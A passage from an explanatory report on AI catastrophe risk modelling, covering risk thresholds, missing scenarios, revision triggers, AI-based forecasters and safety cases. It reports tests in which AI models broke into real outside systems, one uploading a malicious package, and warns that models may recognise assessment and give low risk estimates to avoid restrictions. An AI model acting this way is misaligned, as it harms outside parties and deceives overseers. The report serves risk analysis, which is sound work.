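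Thresholds that combine deaths and money are a further problem because they equate the two at very different rates. The threshold in the survey of 272 experts equates a million deaths with $100 billion, or $100,000 a death. The panel's equates 50 deaths with the same sum, or $2 billion a death, and one of AIRO's forecasts uses a rate of $2.2 million a death. Under the survey's threshold, a software failure that cost $100 billion and killed nobody could count as a catastrophe, as could a pandemic that killed a million people.

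A former ExxonMobil risk assessor argues that the exact number matters little for events this severe in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which opposes building superhuman AI. The assessor recalls that the physicist Arthur Compton would have left the wartime atomic bomb project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been above three in a million. The panel's 0.3% is a thousand times higher, although it refers to a lesser disaster. The assessor also notes that no major AI company has published an estimate of the risk that remains after its safeguards. A government could ask companies for these estimates before researchers agree on a method.

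### Scenarios that nobody has written down

Participants in the workshop thought that many current AI risk models in effect give lower bounds, because they cover only part of the risk. Murray and colleagues, for example, favoured attacks that had been common in the past and measured all harm in dollars. Favouring common attacks makes sense for studying ransomware but is likely to miss new kinds of attack. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

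Omitting scenarios lowers a risk estimate, but errors in the scenarios it includes can raise or lower it, so an incomplete estimate is not necessarily a lower bound. If a model includes scenarios that make up 30% of the true risk but overstates their risk fourfold, its total is 20% too high. EPRI similarly argued that the Reactor Safety Study had overstated the risk, although everyone agreed that it had left things out.

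Several tests in 2026 produced a scenario missing from the nine cyberattack models. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9 in which its AI models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking skills. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), testers had told the AI models they were in a simulation, but a setup fault had connected them to the internet. One AI model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found that the AI models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

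Each of the nine cyberattack models starts with a human attacker who wants money, secrets or disruption. These incidents had no such attacker, so the first factor in the equation would have been zero. Their safeguards were also less independent than they looked. Testers relied on isolation to keep the AI models away from real targets. When that failed, the AI models' own restraint might have stopped them, but the testers had told them that the targets were not real. The Browns Ferry accident was also started by people making a check, in that case with a candle.

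To add these incidents to a risk model, an analyst would need to know how many similar tests had run without trouble. Four break-ins in 50 tests would imply a rate 1,000 times higher than four in 50,000.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find missing scenarios sooner. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. One team would write detailed stories about AI disasters, and insurance underwriters would estimate each disaster's probability and cost. Officials would then combine the results, and the teams would repeat the process. Each round should identify some catastrophes that nobody had imagined before.

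They want the two teams to work independently, so that the people estimating a scenario's probability have no attachment to it. They also argue that the process can reduce exaggerated fears, because a vague catastrophe is easier to believe in than one that somebody has to explain step by step.

The US Treasury has asked insurers that cover terrorism what they would lose if a car bomb spread 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, specifying the date, time and wind. Carpenter (2026) argues in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the federal government should do the same for the most severe AI risks.

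The questions about the Atlanta bomb concern only the losses if the attack happens, which insurers can estimate from records of the buildings and workers they cover. The AI proposal also needs probabilities, for which underwriters have no claims history. They would probably be more disciplined than most people in estimating these, but they would still be relying on judgement, and they would not have to sell a policy at the price they named.

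Detail also makes a scenario's frequency harder to estimate. A bomb at one corner at 11 o'clock on a given Tuesday has almost no chance of happening, so the scenario has to represent thousands of similar attacks. The underwriters must estimate the frequency of the whole group, and different people may disagree about which attacks belong in it. Even so, the exercise would help officials judge how complete their list of scenarios is. If the tenth round still produced as many serious new scenarios as the first, the list would clearly be far from finished.

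### How often to revise

Murray and colleagues report that their human elicitation took weeks or months of specialists' time. Meanwhile, the models kept improving. In May 2024 a leading model, GPT-4o, solved 12.5% of the Cybench puzzles, and by October 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55%. Attackers changed quickly too. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited skills who used an AI agent against 17 organisations in one month in early 2025. By November a Chinese state-backed group was using AI for 80% to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign.

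A well-designed study can postpone the need for a new one. Because Murray and colleagues asked about future test scores as well as current ones, analysts can enter a new model's score and obtain a new estimate the same day. This method stops working once models solve every problem in the test, and it does not account for better defences.

The expert panel's separate forecasts for slow and rapid progress can be reused in a similar way. If those were the only two possibilities, the overall forecast of 0.3% by 2030 would imply a 24% chance of rapid progress. An official who now thinks rapid progress has a 60% chance would calculate

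0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 0.08% ≈ 0.63%

or about twice the panel's figure. This is only a rough guide, since medians do not combine exactly and progress may fall between the two.

Workshop participants did not agree on how often to revise AI risk models, but they generally preferred revising them in response to new evidence rather than only on a fixed schedule. Suitable triggers include a much more capable model, a new kind of attack, a surprising test result or the failure of an important assumption. Jackson and colleagues suggest keeping a register of assumptions and the evidence for each, so that analysts can see which ones a new event undermines.

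Revising an estimate only in response to triggers could push it upwards over time, because alarming events prompt revisions while a quiet year usually doesn't, even though it is also evidence. Somebody must also notice the trigger, and companies may be slow to report one. Adding a fixed review date would deal with both problems with little extra effort.

AIRO avoids the delay by running every week, but the models it uses change, as does the world. Suppose its four models forecast a 1.5%, 5%, 7% and 7.5% chance of catastrophe by 2050, which gives a median of 6%. (The lowest and highest are the actual figures from launch; the middle two are invented.) If a new model that forecasts 2% replaces the one that forecasts 7%, the median falls to 3.5% even though the danger hasn't changed. The institute could separate the effect of a new model from a change in the danger by running the old model alongside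 its replacement for a while and publishing both forecasts.

It is also circular to ask AI models how dangerous AI is. Jackson and colleagues warn that the models' answers reflect their training data, and that more capable models may come to recognise when somebody is assessing them. A model that acts to avoid restrictions might then give a low estimate. There is no evidence that AIRO's models do this, and their median for 2050 is three times the human panel's. Even without deliberate underreporting, a model's estimate could reflect the blind spots of the people who trained it. The four original models came from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, so their errors may well have common causes.

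Human experts have conflicts of interest, as AI forecasters do, and they tire more quickly. AI forecasts are most useful as an early warning that something has changed. They are much less suitable as the only basis for a limit on AI companies, because those companies would have built the forecasting models.

### False precision and the alternative of a written argument

Critics say such numbers look more exact than they are. AIRO's figure of 0.47% has two significant digits, yet the highest of its four forecasts for 2050 was five times the lowest. More detailed models do not necessarily help. Some workshop participants doubted that the data justified much detail and thought the added detail could give a false sense of accuracy.

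Multiplying uncertain estimates compounds their errors. If four inputs could each be wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, their product could be wrong by a factor of about four. With ten inputs the factor is about nine, or 1,024 if all ten errors go the same way. Breaking an attack into steps is worthwhile only if analysts know more about the steps than about the attack as a whole.

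Modellers reply that published numbers let critics find exactly where they disagree. Two specialists who both call a risk "high" may disagree about how many people will attempt an attack, how often they will succeed, or how much damage they will do. Murray and colleagues published specific values so that others could dispute them. Jackson and colleagues add that two models with very different totals may still give the same answer about which safeguard would help most. This use also survived criticism of the Reactor Safety Study, and it is a fair defence as long as officials do not treat the totals as proof that AI is safe.

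Many engineers and AI companies prefer a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. A safety case can include evidence that is hard to quantify, such as how a company supervises its staff, and a regulator can question each step of the reasoning.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) support safety cases but criticise how AI researchers have used them. In other industries, engineers develop the safety argument from the start of a design until the system goes out of service. In AI, developers mostly use safety cases to address whether to release a finished model, often arguing that testers have not found it doing anything dangerous. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aviation, where aircraft are safe because of careful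 decisions throughout their design, not merely because the test flights did not crash. A safety case that is done badly becomes paperwork confirming a decision already made.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that a safety case cannot replace a risk model, because it is not meant to cover every scenario or to estimate likelihood and harm. The paper argues that risk models should supply evidence for safety cases. Even an argument without numbers involves probabilities. If it depends on five independent claims and a reviewer is 95% sure of each, the reviewer should be only about 77% sure of the conclusion. If the claims instead all depend on the same test, a flaw in that test could undermine all five.

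Touzet and colleagues also studied five other fields, including nuclear power, aviation and finance. Each field combined probability estimates with firm requirements that apply whatever the estimated risk. The researchers think AI needs both, but firm guarantees are difficult to give when developers cannot explain how a model reaches its answers. They therefore call for research into AI systems that engineers can prove are safe.
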